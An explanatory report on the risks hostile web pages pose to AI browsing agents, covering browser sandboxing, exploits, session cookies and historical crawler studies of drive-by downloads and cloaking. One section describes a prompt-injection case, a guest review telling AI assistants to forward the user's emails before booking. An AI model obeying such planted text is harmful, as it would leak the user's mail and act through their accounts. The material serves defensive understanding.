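# Malicious web pages and AI browsing agents: the evidence from security crawlers

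## What can a web page do to the agent that opens it?

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser by itself to carry out a task for a user. It opens and reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms. OpenAI offers one in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, and Google has been adding agent features to Chrome. Many of the pages an agent opens come from people unknown to the user and to the agent's maker, and a few of those people are hostile. Security researchers have been measuring a similar problem since the mid-2000s, when they began sending automated browsers to suspect pages to find out which ones attacked the browser.

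Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels for a conference in Lisbon and book the best one. The agent is signed in to the user's mail, which holds the conference dates, and to a travel account with a saved payment card. It may open the travel site, several hotels' own pages, some reviews and a blog post about the neighbourhood. Current agents can do this kind of work. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), all seven agents tested booked a flight on a test website, made a purchase and answered a forum thread, typically within three minutes. This section covers what one hostile page among those the hotel agent opens could do to the agent, the machine it runs on and the two accounts.

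### What a browser does with a page

MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, describes how a browser loads and displays a page. The browser looks up the server's network address, opens a connection and requests the page. The server returns HTML, which is text with tags that mark headings, links, images and so on. The browser parses this into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Wherever the HTML refers to an image, a style sheet or a script, the browser requests that too, often from another company's server. It compiles and runs the scripts, which are JavaScript programs that can change the tree. Then it works out the style and position of every visible element and paints the result.

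A page's scripts matter most for security. A hotel's page may carry one program from the hotel and another from an advertising network, and the browser runs both automatically. Opening a page therefore means running strangers' code, usually before anyone has read the text. Images, fonts and HTML are also a way in, because they come from strangers too and the browser code that decodes them is complicated enough to contain mistakes.

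### How the browser contains that code

This is usually harmless because the browser tightly limits what a page's code can do. The details below describe Chrome and Chromium, the open-source project Google builds Chrome from. They matter because many agents use a Chromium-based browser.

The same-origin policy limits what one page's scripts can learn about another page. An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port. Google's site for web developers, web.dev, gives the rule of thumb that a page may generally embed material from another origin but may not read it. So a hotel's page can display a picture from a mail provider's server, but its scripts cannot read the inbox open in the next tab.

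The browser sandbox is the set of restrictions that isolate code in a page's process from the rest of the machine. Chrome parses pages and runs their scripts in processes called renderers. According to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*, a renderer can freely use only processor time and memory. It cannot write to the disk or open its own window. For anything else, it must send a request to the browser process, which has wider privileges and also manages cookies and saved passwords. The sandbox depends on the operating system to enforce these restrictions, so it does not protect against a flaw in the operating system's kernel.

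Site isolation combines the two ideas by putting pages from different sites into different renderers and withholding most kinds of one site's sensitive data from another site's renderer. Even if the hotel's page takes over its own renderer process, the inbox is not in that process. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the full desktop version arrived in Chrome 77 and is meant to withstand an attacker who completely controls a renderer. On Android, however, Chrome isolates only some sites, mainly those that users log into. A "site" also means a registered domain, so two subdomains of one company can still share a process.

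Chrome's engineers did this because they assume that determined attackers will manage to take over a renderer. As evidence, they cite the number of potentially exploitable bugs in renderer code in five successive releases: 10, 5, 13, 13 and 15. These counts include only bugs that the team found or somebody reported.

An attacker who relies on code therefore usually needs more than one flaw. Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)* describes a typical first step from June 2026, a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine that let a crafted page run code of the attacker's choice inside the sandbox. That alone gains rather little, because the attacker controls only the renderer, the process that handles the attacker's own page. Reaching the user's files or inbox takes another flaw in the browser process, the isolation between sites or the operating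 system. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company's AI tools found such a flaw, which had been in the code for more than 13 years and would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser into reading local files.

### Exploits, patches and cookies

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its maker did not allow. A drive-by download is an attack in which opening a page is enough to install software on the visitor's machine, without a click or consent. In the crawler studies, the term mostly has this strict sense, though some writers also apply it to downloads that a user approves by mistake.

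A zero-day is a flaw with no patch yet. Attackers still find zero-days in Chrome. Besides the June case, eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026) reported another in November. An n-day is a flaw with a patch that some machines have not installed. N-days take less work to exploit because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. For this reason, Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns against updating only when a fix concerns a known attack.

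Chromium's source code is public, so a fix for a security flaw appears there before it reaches users. Attackers who watch the code can work backwards from the fix to an exploit, as *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) explained to Chrome's developers. The patch gap is the time between the public fix and its arrival in the running browser. Ressler counts only the time until Google ships the update, but a browser keeps running the old code until it is restarted. Google now regards that wait as a significant part of the risk, alongside the one or two days it needs to triage, fix, test and release. For an agent, the length of the gap depends on whoever maintains its browser, who may not be the user.

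A session cookie is a token that a site issues when a user logs in. The browser stores it and sends it with later requests to that site to prove that the user is signed in. Anyone who has the cookie can usually act as the user without the password or the code from the user's phone. The hotel agent needs no passwords as long as its browser holds valid cookies for the mail and travel accounts.

### The agent's loop, and where its browser runs

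An agent works in a loop. Software around the model sends it the current state of the browser, the model returns a command, such as clicking a certain button or entering text in a certain field, and the software carries it out. The page changes and the loop repeats. Wang and colleagues distinguish agents that receive the page's structure from the DOM, agents that receive annotated screenshots, and agents that receive both. OpenAI describes its computer-using agent as working from screenshots, reasoning over each one and then operating a virtual mouse and keyboard.

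When a page's style rules hide an element completely, the browser does not paint it, but the element stays in the DOM. An agent that reads the DOM may therefore receive text that no human visitor would see, unless its software filters it out. Any text the agent receives from the page, hidden or visible, ends up in the same context as the user's request.

The browser in this cycle may run in any of three places, and its location affects which accounts are within reach and whose machine an exploit would run on.

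The agent may run in the user's own browser, as an extension (Claude for Chrome) or a built-in feature (Atlas), and can then use the sessions the user already has open. In the hotel example, nobody has to sign in. OpenAI therefore prevents the Atlas agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching the file system, and makes it pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure that the user is watching. These limits restrict what the model does, so they do not stop an exploit, which does not go through the model.

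The agent may also use a separate browser on the user's machine, such as the one inside the ChatGPT desktop app or one that a developer's script starts. If this browser starts with an empty profile, it exposes only the accounts that the user signs in to there. But it still runs on the user's computer, so an exploit that escapes the sandbox can reach the user's files.

The agent may instead use a server-side browser, a full browser that a service runs on its own servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps working after the user has closed the laptop and does not use the accounts signed in on the user's device. An exploit there affects OpenAI's computer, not the user's. Some server-side browsers have defects, such as old versions or a disabled sandbox. OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites at first. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported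 that it gained a login form on August 25, 2026, and that, according to OpenAI, the model never sees the password. The session then remains on OpenAI's machine until it expires or the user clears it. ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI product, lets the user take over its remote browser to log in, and OpenAI says that it captures no screenshots during that time. Both arrangements protect the password, but a browser that has signed in to the user's mail account still holds a cookie for it.

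### Two routes of attack

A page can carry code that attacks the browser. In the hotel example, one hotel's page contains a script or a malformed image that triggers a flaw in the renderer. The model isn't involved, so its judgement can't prevent the attack. The attacker needs a flaw in the exact browser version that is running, and usually a second one to escape the sandbox. An update that fixes either flaw stops the attack. The defences are the same ones that protect human users: quick patches, the sandbox and site isolation.

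A web page can attack an agent's model through prompt injection, which is text placed in the page so that a model reading it takes it as an instruction. For example, a guest review on a travel site might end with a note telling AI assistants that they must forward the user's latest emails to a certain address before they can complete the booking. The page is well formed and contains no hostile script, so the browser handles it normally. If the model follows the instruction, it opens the user's mail tab and forwards the messages, and to the mail provider this looks like the user's own activity.

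The same-origin policy does not help here, because it restricts what pages can read from each other, and the data is read by the agent, which has permission to do so. Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's influence is effectively a "Site Isolation bypass", with severe consequences in a local browser where the user is logged in. Parker considers prompt injection the primary new threat to such agents. The injected instructions can appear on a hostile site, in a third-party frame or in a user's review, so the attacker need not control the site or lure anyone to an unfamiliar address.

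Chrome's defences against malicious text therefore differ from its defences against code, and are mostly outside the model. Google trains the model on known attacks. A second model vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal, and is given a description of each proposed action but not the raw page. Chrome also restricts which origins the agent may use for a given task, scans pages for injected instructions, and tries to get the user's confirmation before a purchase or a message. Parker acknowledges that the scanner cannot catch everything. A vendor can fix a memory bug and then check that the exploit no longer works, but developers have so far only made models less likely to follow a stranger's text.

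An agent protected against one route may therefore still be vulnerable to the other. A fully patched browser will still display the poisoned review, and an exploit could take over the browser even if the model never obeyed instructions on a page. An attack can combine the routes, for instance if injected text sends the agent to a page that carries an exploit, but each step would still need its own flaw.

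### Honeyclients

A honeyclient is an automated browser that researchers run on a monitored machine and send to suspect pages to see whether the pages attack it. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2008) describes one called Capture-HPC. In May 2007 the researchers ran twelve copies of it, with Windows XP and Internet Explorer 6 in virtual machines, to open a long list of addresses. During each visit the program checked for changes that ordinary browsing does not cause, such as new files, new processes or altered Windows registry entries. A list of permitted changes, including writes to the browser's cache, reduced false alarms. When the program detected any other change, it recorded the page as malicious and reset the virtual machine before the next visit. Because the method looks for effects rather than known attack code, it can catch previously unknown exploits.

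Like the honeyclient, the hotel agent automatically opens pages, many of them unknown, and no person looks at each address first. A page that could take over the honeyclient could also take over the agent's browser if that browser had the same flaw.

That is a big condition, though, because the researchers wanted attacks and left Windows and the browser without later patches, expecting the default installation to attract many. An agent's maker has good reason to install those patches. A successful attack on the hotel agent could also do more harm, since it could lead to two live accounts. The honeyclient had no mailbox or payment card, so an attacker who captured it got only a virtual machine that was about to be reset.

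The honeyclient also had no AI model that a page could deceive. Capture-HPC judged pages by changes to files, processes and the registry, and the Honeynet Project excluded phishing pages and other attacks that don't cause such changes. The review with instructions for AI assistants doesn't cause them either, so Capture-HPC would have classed that page as benign.

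## How often did security crawlers find pages that attacked them?

Between 2005 and 2012, several teams sent honeyclients to large numbers of web pages and counted how many attacked. They published rates from 0.07% to 10%. The rates differ mostly because the teams chose pages differently and used browsers of different ages, so any single rate is easy to misread on its own. Almost all of the rates describe Internet Explorer on Windows XP. Internet Explorer 6 had no equivalent of Chrome's renderer sandbox, so an attacker often needed only one flaw to install a program.

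### Detecting an exploit nobody has seen before

Like Capture-HPC, the honeyclient that Microsoft Research ran in 2005 looked for the effects of an attack, not for known attack code. Wang, Beck and colleagues, in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, describe the steps:

1. A controller starts a virtual machine with a clean copy of Windows.
2. Inside it, a small program (the "monkey") launches the browser and opens the page.
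3. The monkey clicks on nothing. If the page asks for permission to install something, it gets no answer.
4. The monkey waits about two minutes, because some attacks start late or need time to download their files.
5. Monitoring software lists any program files that appeared or changed outside the browser's own folders, any processes the browser started, and any changes to sensitive registry entries.
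6. If the list shows an attack, the controller records the page, destroys the virtual machine and starts a clean one.

Nobody agreed to install anything, so a new program outside the browser's folders must have arrived through a security flaw. This inference doesn't require knowing which flaw it was. If the machine was fully patched, the flaw must have been a zero-day.

Microsoft ran the test in three passes. First, unpatched machines opened up to ten pages at once, and when something changed on a machine, the system reopened each page alone to find which one caused it. Other machines then followed the automatic redirects from each attacking page to find the pages that supplied the exploits. Finally, patched machines repeatedly revisited the attacking pages to check for newer exploits.

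The method misses any exploit that makes no lasting change to the machine. Wang, Beck and colleagues acknowledge this, but most spyware and Trojans of the time had to survive a reboot, so they left files or registry entries behind. This gap would matter more for a browsing agent. Code that hijacked the browser only to copy its session cookies would need no new file or process, and HoneyMonkey would have classed the page as harmless. HoneyMonkey would also have missed a page that waited longer than two minutes or recognised its visitor as a machine. The counts below are therefore closer to minimums, even for the browsers the researchers used.

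### Microsoft's counts and the effect of patches

For their first list, Wang, Beck and colleagues collected 16,190 suspicious URLs. They searched for sites known to install spyware, took addresses from published blocking lists, and followed links from attack pages they had already found. The pages at 207 of these URLs (1.28%) attacked the crawler. The researchers call this rate an upper bound, which would apply to someone who never installs patches and visits only dubious sites.

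Their other list held the million URLs that users of a search engine clicked most often. Of these, 710 (0.071%) attacked, about an eighteenth of the rate on the suspicious list. The more popular URLs within that million were little safer than the rest, since the attackers were spread fairly evenly down the ranking and eleven were in the top 10,000. Many of the attacking pages offered song lyrics, wallpapers or video game cheats, or were about celebrities or wrestling.

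The team followed redirects from the 207 suspicious pages and found more attacking pages, bringing the total to 752 URLs on 288 sites. They then checked which versions of Windows XP each URL could infect. SP1 and SP2 are service packs, Microsoft's large bundles of updates, and SP2 is the newer.

| Windows XP machine, May/June 2005 | URLs that infected it | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SP1, no later patches | 688 | 268 |
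| SP2, no later patches | 204 | 115 |
| SP2, patched up to early 2005 | 17 | 10 |
| SP2, fully patched | 0 | 0 |

So a machine that was only a few months behind on its patches was safe from all but 17 of the 752. Exploit code for most of the newer flaws was public, but few attackers had adopted it. Wang, Beck and colleagues suggest that the old exploits were reliable and still worked on plenty of victims, while new ones took effort to test and might attract the attention of knowledgeable users.

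The count in the last row stayed at zero until early July 2005. By then, a flaw in a Windows component called javaprxy.dll was public knowledge, but Microsoft had no patch for it and didn't know whether anyone was exploiting it. Within two and a half hours of scanning, one of the patched HoneyMonkeys found a page that was. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 URLs began using the exploit. Of these, 25 redirected visitors to the same site, which supplied the exploit and which the team had not seen before.

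Starting one day after the patch was released, another 53 URLs on 12 sites began exploiting the flaw, and all of them relied on one other supplier. That supplier evidently expected enough people to be slow to update. Most of the pages stopped exploiting it after Microsoft sent takedown notices.

A patched browser's risk in 2005 was therefore too uneven for a yearly average to describe well. For weeks none of the known attackers could compromise it, and then within days 26 could, mainly because of one supplier's decision.

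### A browser that says yes

HoneyMonkey ignored every dialog box. In *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web*, Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues at the University of Washington tested what happened if the browser answered them. They ran Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP with no service packs, in one configuration that accepted every security prompt and another that refused them all. These prompts included requests to run ActiveX controls, which were small programs that a page could load into Internet Explorer.

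Their detector resembled Microsoft's but added a spyware scan. It flagged a page as suspicious if visiting it started a new process, put a file in the wrong place, made a sensitive registry change or caused a crash. The team then scanned the virtual machine with a commercial anti-spyware tool and counted the page only if the tool found spyware. They also ran the machine's clock at fifteen times normal speed to trigger timed attacks, and closed each page and its pop-ups properly because some pages attacked when closed.

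In May 2005 they opened 45,000 URLs: 5,000 from each of eight categories (adult, celebrity, games, children's, music, news, pirated software and wallpaper sites) and 5,000 reached by following random links. The browser that accepted prompts was infected with spyware by 2,675 URLs, or 5.9%. The browser that refused them was infected by 690, or 1.5%. Only these 690 URLs delivered drive-by downloads in the strict sense.

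In October the team repeated the searches and opened 45,000 new URLs. The rates had fallen to 0.4% for the accepting browser and 0.2% for the refusing one. They also reopened the URLs from May, and only 37 still infected the refusing browser. Some sites had disappeared, and others looked the same but no longer attacked. Moshchuk and colleagues think that automatic updates, anti-spyware tools and lawsuits may have made distributing spyware less attractive, though they could not establish the cause.

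The difference between the two configurations matters for browsing agents because they have to respond to dialog boxes to complete many of their tasks. An agent's risk therefore lies somewhere between those of the two browsers, depending on how the model answers. In May 2005, accepting the prompts roughly quadrupled the number of infections. The additional pages relied on the visitor agreeing to install something rather than on a software flaw, so fixing browser bugs would not have stopped them. OpenAI's ban on downloads and extensions for its Atlas agent addresses this kind of infection by taking the decision away from the model.

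The same was true of Firefox in another October crawl of 45,000 URLs, where 36 infected a browser that accepted prompts and none infected one that refused them. The pages used a signed Java applet that asked for permission. Their scripts checked the visitor's browser and sent Internet Explorer an ActiveX attack instead of the applet.

### Google's counts, 2006 to 2007

Google had copies of billions of pages for its search index, so it could look for malicious pages on a much larger scale, but it could not open them all in a virtual machine. *The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team first ran a quick filter over the stored copies to find signs such as heavily disguised JavaScript or a frame that pointed to a known malware host. The team then opened only the suspicious pages in Internet Explorer in a virtual machine. By early 2007 it had tested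 about 4.5 million URLs this way. About 450,000 of them installed malware without consent, and another 700,000 seemed malicious, though with lower confidence.

That is a rate of 10%, which the paper notes is much larger than the Washington figure. But the Washington team, unlike Google, had not filtered its pages for signs of an exploit. The 10% mainly reflects how well Google's filter worked, as Provos and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper. We can infer very little from it about the chance of meeting an attack on the web.

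A year later, *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) covered January to October 2007. The system now filtered about a billion pages a day and opened about a million of them in unpatched copies of Internet Explorer for about two minutes each. Over the ten months it tested 66.5 million URLs and found 3.4 million malicious ones, on 181,699 sites. The malware itself came from only 9,340 distribution sites.

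These totals depend on two choices of threshold. At the setting the team chose, the filter wrongly passed on about one harmless page in a thousand and missed about 40% of malicious pages, which never reached the virtual machines by this route. The system then called a page malicious only if the visit changed the machine and at least one antivirus program recognised something the page had sent. Google listed another 3.4 million URLs as suspicious because they changed the machine without setting off any antivirus program. Including them would have doubled the total.

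The 2008 paper also has three measurements that come closer to a user's experience. The first is that about 1.3% of queries to Google's search engine returned at least one result that Google had labelled malicious. An agent asked to compare hotels would probably start with a search, so this figure is relevant to its risk, although the agent may not open the malicious result. If each search returned ten results, at least 0.13% of all results must have been malicious, and more if malicious results tended to appear together.

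About 6,000 (0.6%) of the million URLs that appeared most often in search results belonged to sites that Google had found malicious at some point in the ten months. The team also tested a random sample of 7.2 million URLs and sorted about half of them by subject. About 0.24% of the adult pages were malicious, and in other categories the share was as low as 0.018%. Most of the malicious pages were still on ordinary subjects, because there are so many more ordinary pages. Attackers had broken into legitimate sites or reached them through advertising, so choosing sites carefully reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

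### Popular sites in 2012

Five years later, the security company Barracuda checked the front pages of the 25,000 most popular domains every day in February and May 2012. Royal, in *Quantifying Maliciousness in Alexa Top-Ranked Domains*, reports that 58 of them served a drive-by download at least once in February, and 39 in May. The browser was again an easy target, which Royal's slides list as Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP SP2 without further patches, with old versions of Adobe Reader, Flash and Java. The system recorded the network traffic during each visit and looked for a program file being sent to the virtual machine. A person then checked each case it found.

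By this time, attackers targeted plug-ins more than the browser. In May, 34 of the 39 sites tried to exploit Java. The attack came through an advertising network on 18 of the sites, and attackers had broken into the other 21 directly in some way. Royal had expected advertising to account for most cases.

Royal also estimated how many people these sites had harmed. In February about 10.5 million users received malicious content. About half of all users ran Windows with Internet Explorer or Firefox, 73% of PC users had Java, and 42% of those had a vulnerable version. Multiplying these shares gives about 15.6%, or 1.6 million people. The calculation assumes the shares are independent, which they may not be, but Royal notes that the control panels of criminals' exploit kits showed success rates of 12% to 17%. So a site that always infected the honeyclient infected perhaps one in six of its real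 visitors.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table sets these results beside those of the Honeynet Project, whose Capture-HPC machines opened two very different lists of URLs in 2007.

| Study | Date | Sample | Browser | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Beck and colleagues | May/June 2005 | 16,190 suspicious URLs | Internet Explorer 6, unpatched Windows XP SP1 and SP2 | 207 (1.28%) |
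| Wang, Beck and colleagues | 2005 | 1,000,000 popular URLs | Same | 710 (0.071%) |
| Moshchuk and colleagues | May 2005 | 45,000 URLs, mostly from chosen categories | Internet Explorer 6, Windows XP without service packs | Accepting prompts: 2,675 (5.9%). Refusing: 690 (1.5%) |
| Moshchuk and colleagues | October 2005 | 45,000 new URLs | Same | Accepting: 186 (0.4%). Refusing: 92 (0.2%) |
| Moshchuk and colleagues | October 2005 | 45,000 URLs from more domains | Firefox 1.0.6, Windows XP without service packs | Accepting: 36 (0.08%). Refusing: 0 |
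| Provos and colleagues | March 2006 to early 2007 | About 4.5 million URLs that passed a filter | Internet Explorer | About 450,000 (10%) |
| Honeynet Project | May 2007 | 302,812 URLs from searches, spam and other sources | Internet Explorer 6, Windows XP SP2, no later patches | 306 (0.10%) |
| Honeynet Project | 2007 | 27,812 URLs from lists of bad sites | Same | 1,937 (7.0%) |
| Provos and colleagues | January to October 2007 | 66.5 million URLs, mostly ones that passed a filter | Unpatched Internet Explorer | 3.4 million (5.1%) |
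| Provos and colleagues | January to October 2007 | Top million URLs in search results | Same | About 6,000 (0.6%) on sites malicious at some point |
| Royal | February 2012 | 25,000 most popular domains, daily | Internet Explorer 6, Windows XP SP2, old plug-ins | 58 (0.23%) during the month |
| Royal | May 2012 | Same | Same | 39 (0.16%) during the month |

The Honeynet Project's two rows show the effect of **URL choice** most clearly, because the project used the same browser for both. Its lists of known bad sites had an attack rate about 70 times that of its general list. Within the general list, 0.57% of adult pages attacked the browser, compared with 0.04% of news pages.

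The results are much closer together without the samples that researchers picked for signs of malice. Microsoft found attacks at 0.071% of popular URLs, and the Honeynet Project found them at 0.10% overall, or 0.04% without the adult pages. In Washington's May crawl, 6 of the 5,000 URLs from random links (0.12%) infected the refusing browser. Google's random sample gave between 0.018% and 0.24%, depending on the subject. For someone using an unpatched Internet Explorer between 2005 and 2007, one page in a thousand seems a reasonable rough estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

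**Patch level.** That rough figure applies to browsers whose owners hadn't kept them patched. None of the 752 URLs compromised Microsoft's fully patched machine in May and June 2005. In May 2007 the Honeynet Project reopened 2,289 malicious URLs with a fully patched Internet Explorer 6, and no attack succeeded. It also opened about 30,000 adult URLs with Firefox 1.5 and Opera 8, and recorded no successful attacks on either. Researchers had disclosed more serious flaws in Firefox 1.5 than in Internet Explorer 6 SP2, but attackers apparently didn't think Firefox was worth targeting. A prevalence figure therefore describes a set of pages opened with a particular browser, and it can't be applied to another browser without evidence about what attackers target.

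**The definition of an attack.** The definition alone can greatly change the result, as a much later study shows. In *Analyzing Attacks on Client-Side Honeypots from Representative Malicious Web Sites*, Foley, Rowe and Nguyen (2022) used Thug, a program that imitates an old version of Internet Explorer, to visit 37,415 web servers at random internet addresses. Thug flagged about 5.5% of them for suspicious use of ActiveX, but an antivirus scan of everything the servers sent found only 18 malware files, which came from at most 0.05% of the servers. On a commercial blacklist of 83,667 servers, Thug flagged only 1.1% for such use.

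Foley and colleagues think the blacklist mainly contained servers that store malware, while other sites carry the code that fetches it. That may be part of the explanation, but a warning triggered five times as often by random servers as by blacklisted ones probably also flagged a good deal of harmless code, so the 5.5% is weak evidence of attacks.

Microsoft and Google each examined a list of the top million URLs, and Google's count of malicious ones was about eight times Microsoft's. Microsoft counted individual pages that attacked when its machines visited. Google counted every URL on a site that had been malicious at any time in ten months, so a site that was malicious for only a week could add a hundred popular pages to the total.

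Royal's percentages also need care because they depend on the period measured. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers find many popular sites serving drive-by downloads* (2012) put the February result at just over 0.2% of sites for the month but under 0.01% for an average day, when two sites were serving malware. The May data fit this. Royal found that a site stayed malicious for about 36 hours on average, so 39 sites over a 31-day month come to about 1.9 at any moment. Someone who opened one of the 25,000 front pages at random would have had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of meeting an attack, less than a twentieth of the monthly figure.

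People don't choose popular sites at random either. Virus Bulletin describes an attack in March 2012 on nu.nl, a large Dutch news site, which began around lunchtime, when traffic usually peaked. The site was clean again within an hour, but by then an estimated 100,000 people had been exposed. A daily count of sites would record this attack as one site on one day, and only if the crawler visited during that hour.

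**Clustering.** The pages in these samples were not independent, which can greatly distort a rate. In the Washington crawl of May 2005, 500 of the 690 URLs that infected the refusing browser were on three games sites. Without those sites, the rate would have been about 0.4% instead of 1.5%. Of the 2,675 URLs that infected the accepting browser, 1,451 were on eleven sites for pirated software. Between May and October, the share of URLs that infected the accepting browser fell by 93%, but the share of domains only halved, from 3.4% to 1.6%. Much of the fall in the URL rate came from a few sites with many infectious URLs dropping out of the sample. Because so few domains account for the totals, the 45,000 URLs give a much less precise estimate than 45,000 independent URLs would.

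Malicious sites often got their exploits from the same suppliers. One supplier in Microsoft's popular-list data supplied 75 websites, and Google found single distribution sites that served more than 21,000 others. The Honeynet Project blocked the servers on two public blacklists, which contained only 12% of the malicious servers it had found, and then reopened its 306 malicious URLs. Only one attack still worked, because the lists included nearly all the servers from which the pages fetched their exploits, even though they missed most of the pages themselves.

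This dependence also makes the rate change sharply over short periods. In Google's data, attacks through advertising came in short spikes, because one malicious advertisement could appear on thousands of sites almost at once and vanish from all of them when the network removed it. These attacks accounted for 2% of the malicious sites, but 12% of the malicious results when Google weighted sites by how often they appeared in searches. A crawl during a spike would have found a much higher rate of malicious pages than a crawl between spikes.

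## How do pages recognise automated visitors, and what do they show them?

Cloaking means showing different versions of a page to different visitors. An attacker who can recognise a security crawler can show it a harmless version and still attack everyone else. Crawlers therefore undercount malicious pages, and Google's data give a rough idea of the size of the undercount for some years. Attackers who target browsing agents may instead benefit from showing the hostile version only to automated visitors.

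### Evasions that Microsoft expected

When Wang, Beck and colleagues described HoneyMonkey, Microsoft's honeyclient, they expected attackers to start avoiding it. They listed three ways to identify its machines.

The easiest way for a malicious site to avoid Microsoft's crawler was to block the internet addresses of the machines running it. Microsoft planned to counter this by running the crawler through several internet providers that assign changing addresses. An attacker who blocked all of those providers would lose many potential victims, since the ten largest US providers served over 62% of the country's internet users.

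A page could also test whether a visitor was human. HoneyMonkey never clicked on a dialog box, so a page could ask a simple question in one, attack only visitors who clicked OK, and set a cookie to avoid asking again. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for programs, would be a stricter test, but Wang, Beck and colleagues thought it would look suspicious because most harmless sites did not use them then. Neither test would do much to screen out current agents, which click on dialog boxes and, according to the *FP-Agent* study by Wang and colleagues, can solve CAPTCHAs.

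Code on the page could also look for signs of a virtual machine, for instance by timing operations that run slowly on one. To counter this, Microsoft made a version of HoneyMonkey that ran directly on ordinary hardware and restored the disk after each infection, so the team could compare its results with those from virtual machines. The team also expected checks for virtual machines to become less useful to attackers as more people used such machines for ordinary work. An attacker who avoided all virtual machines today would probably also fail to attack many agents that run in the cloud.

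Attackers who delay their attacks or launch them at random infect fewer people. If a page waits longer than the two minutes HoneyMonkey spends on it, many people will have left. If it attacks one visit in ten at random, it infects a tenth as many people, and a crawler may still find whoever supplies the exploit. The largest exploit supplier Microsoft found among popular pages supplied 75 websites. If each of them attacked in this way, a single pass over all 75 would miss the supplier with a probability of 0.9^75, or about 0.04%.

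In 2005, Moshchuk and colleagues found that some pages delayed their attacks. All the timed attacks they observed started within fifteen seconds, so one real second per page was enough with the machine's clock sped up. Other pages changed their content at random between visits. In the May crawl of games sites, 500 URLs infected the browser that refused every prompt and only 493 infected the browser that accepted them, although an exploit that doesn't need permission should work on both. The changing content may have had nothing to do with crawlers, but it could still cause a crawler that visited only once to miss an attack.

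### Tests of evasion in 2011

By 2011 several of these methods were standard in exploit kits, the packaged software behind many attack pages. *Escape from Monkey Island* (Kapravelos, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports that kits commonly attacked each internet address only once, limited their attacks to certain countries and avoided addresses that belonged to security researchers. One campaign attacked only after the visitor clicked on a link or released the mouse button.

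Kapravelos and colleagues tested eight evasions on four honeyclients, including the Honeynet Project's Capture-HPC. They started with a known Internet Explorer 7 exploit that all four detected, then modified it to use each evasion in turn. Five evasions, including a check for a virtual machine, a delay, and an attack that ran entirely in the browser's memory, got past all four programs. Two more got past every program except one called Shelia, and the remaining one got past only Shelia.

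The in-memory attack confirmed that code can steal data without making the changes that honeyclients check for. The team's program, which the honeyclients did not detect, recorded keystrokes from inside the browser's own process and sent them out as ordinary web requests. It also altered scripts in the browser's cache, where honeyclients treat changes as normal, so that the infection came back after a restart.

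To see how much evasion mattered, the team ran Capture-HPC on 33,557 URLs from spam, web crawls and user submissions, and it flagged 644. The team's own tool, Wepawet, looks for malicious JavaScript directly instead of waiting for changes to the machine, and it flagged 9,230 of the same URLs. Capture-HPC had classed as harmless 8,835 URLs that Wepawet found malicious or suspicious.

Wepawet reports an attack that could work on some computer, while Capture-HPC reports only attacks that worked on its own, with whatever plug-ins it had. It would therefore be wrong to multiply Capture-HPC's counts by fourteen. To learn more about the missed pages, the team searched them for signs of evasion. They found 1,894 checks of the referrer, the address of the page that the visitor came from, which a honeyclient that opens addresses from a list normally doesn't send. They also found several hundred uses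 each of timers and of code that reacts to the mouse. Harmless pages use these functions too, so the counts are only an upper limit on deliberate evasion of these kinds. The team found no code that detects virtual machines, even after trying to unscramble code that the attackers had disguised.

Some malware escaped detection by accident. In one case, it restarted the virtual machine straight after infecting it, which stopped Capture-HPC before it could report the attack. In another, it closed every command window, including the one running Capture-HPC. Both times, the controlling server handled this as a honeyclient crash, restored a clean machine and lost the record of the attack.

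An agent would pass most of the tests these pages used to avoid attacking honeyclients. It often follows a link from a search result, so it sends a referrer, and it clicks on things. An attack page designed to avoid attacking crawlers would therefore often treat an agent as a person.

### How many sites cloaked against Google

Google has the best measurements of cloaking by sites that carried exploits. *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) covers about 160 million pages on 8 million sites that Google's malware scanners visited between December 2006 and October 2010. Because Google kept improving the scanners during those years, the team re-scored all the stored pages with the October 2010 version. Any trend in the results should therefore come from changes in the pages rather than improvements in the scanners.

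The study looked only at the simplest kind of cloaking, in which a server refuses to send hostile content to certain internet addresses. An attacker can set this up with a small change to the server's settings. In 2008 Google noticed that some malware servers had stopped sending malware to its scanners but still sent it to users. It began to request the same content from addresses with no connection to Google and compare the responses.

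The number of sites that loaded content from a cloaking server peaked at over 200,000 in August 2009. Attackers had just altered thousands of sites to send visitors to one such server, gumblar.cn. Rajab and colleagues attribute part of the rise to Google's improved detection of cloaking servers, but think the trend is real.

Google could flag a site that showed its scanner nothing hostile if the site loaded content from a server with a record of distributing malware. In 2007 and 2008, this was the only evidence against 7.21% of the sites Google considered bad. The share rose to 36.5% in 2009 and 48.5% in 2010, when a scanner that relied only on the content it received would have missed nearly half of these sites.

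### Correcting a count for cloaking

Attackers show a clean page to crawlers they recognise, so a crawler's count of attacking sites is a lower bound. If a share *c* of these sites cloak against the crawler, it counts only the remaining 1 − *c*, so the true number is its count divided by 1 − *c*. With Google's values of *c*, the correction is as follows.

| Period | Share with only a reputation signal (*c*) | Multiply the count by |
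| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 and 2008 | 7.21% | 1.08 |
| 2009 | 36.5% | 1.57 |
| 2010 | 48.5% | 1.94 |

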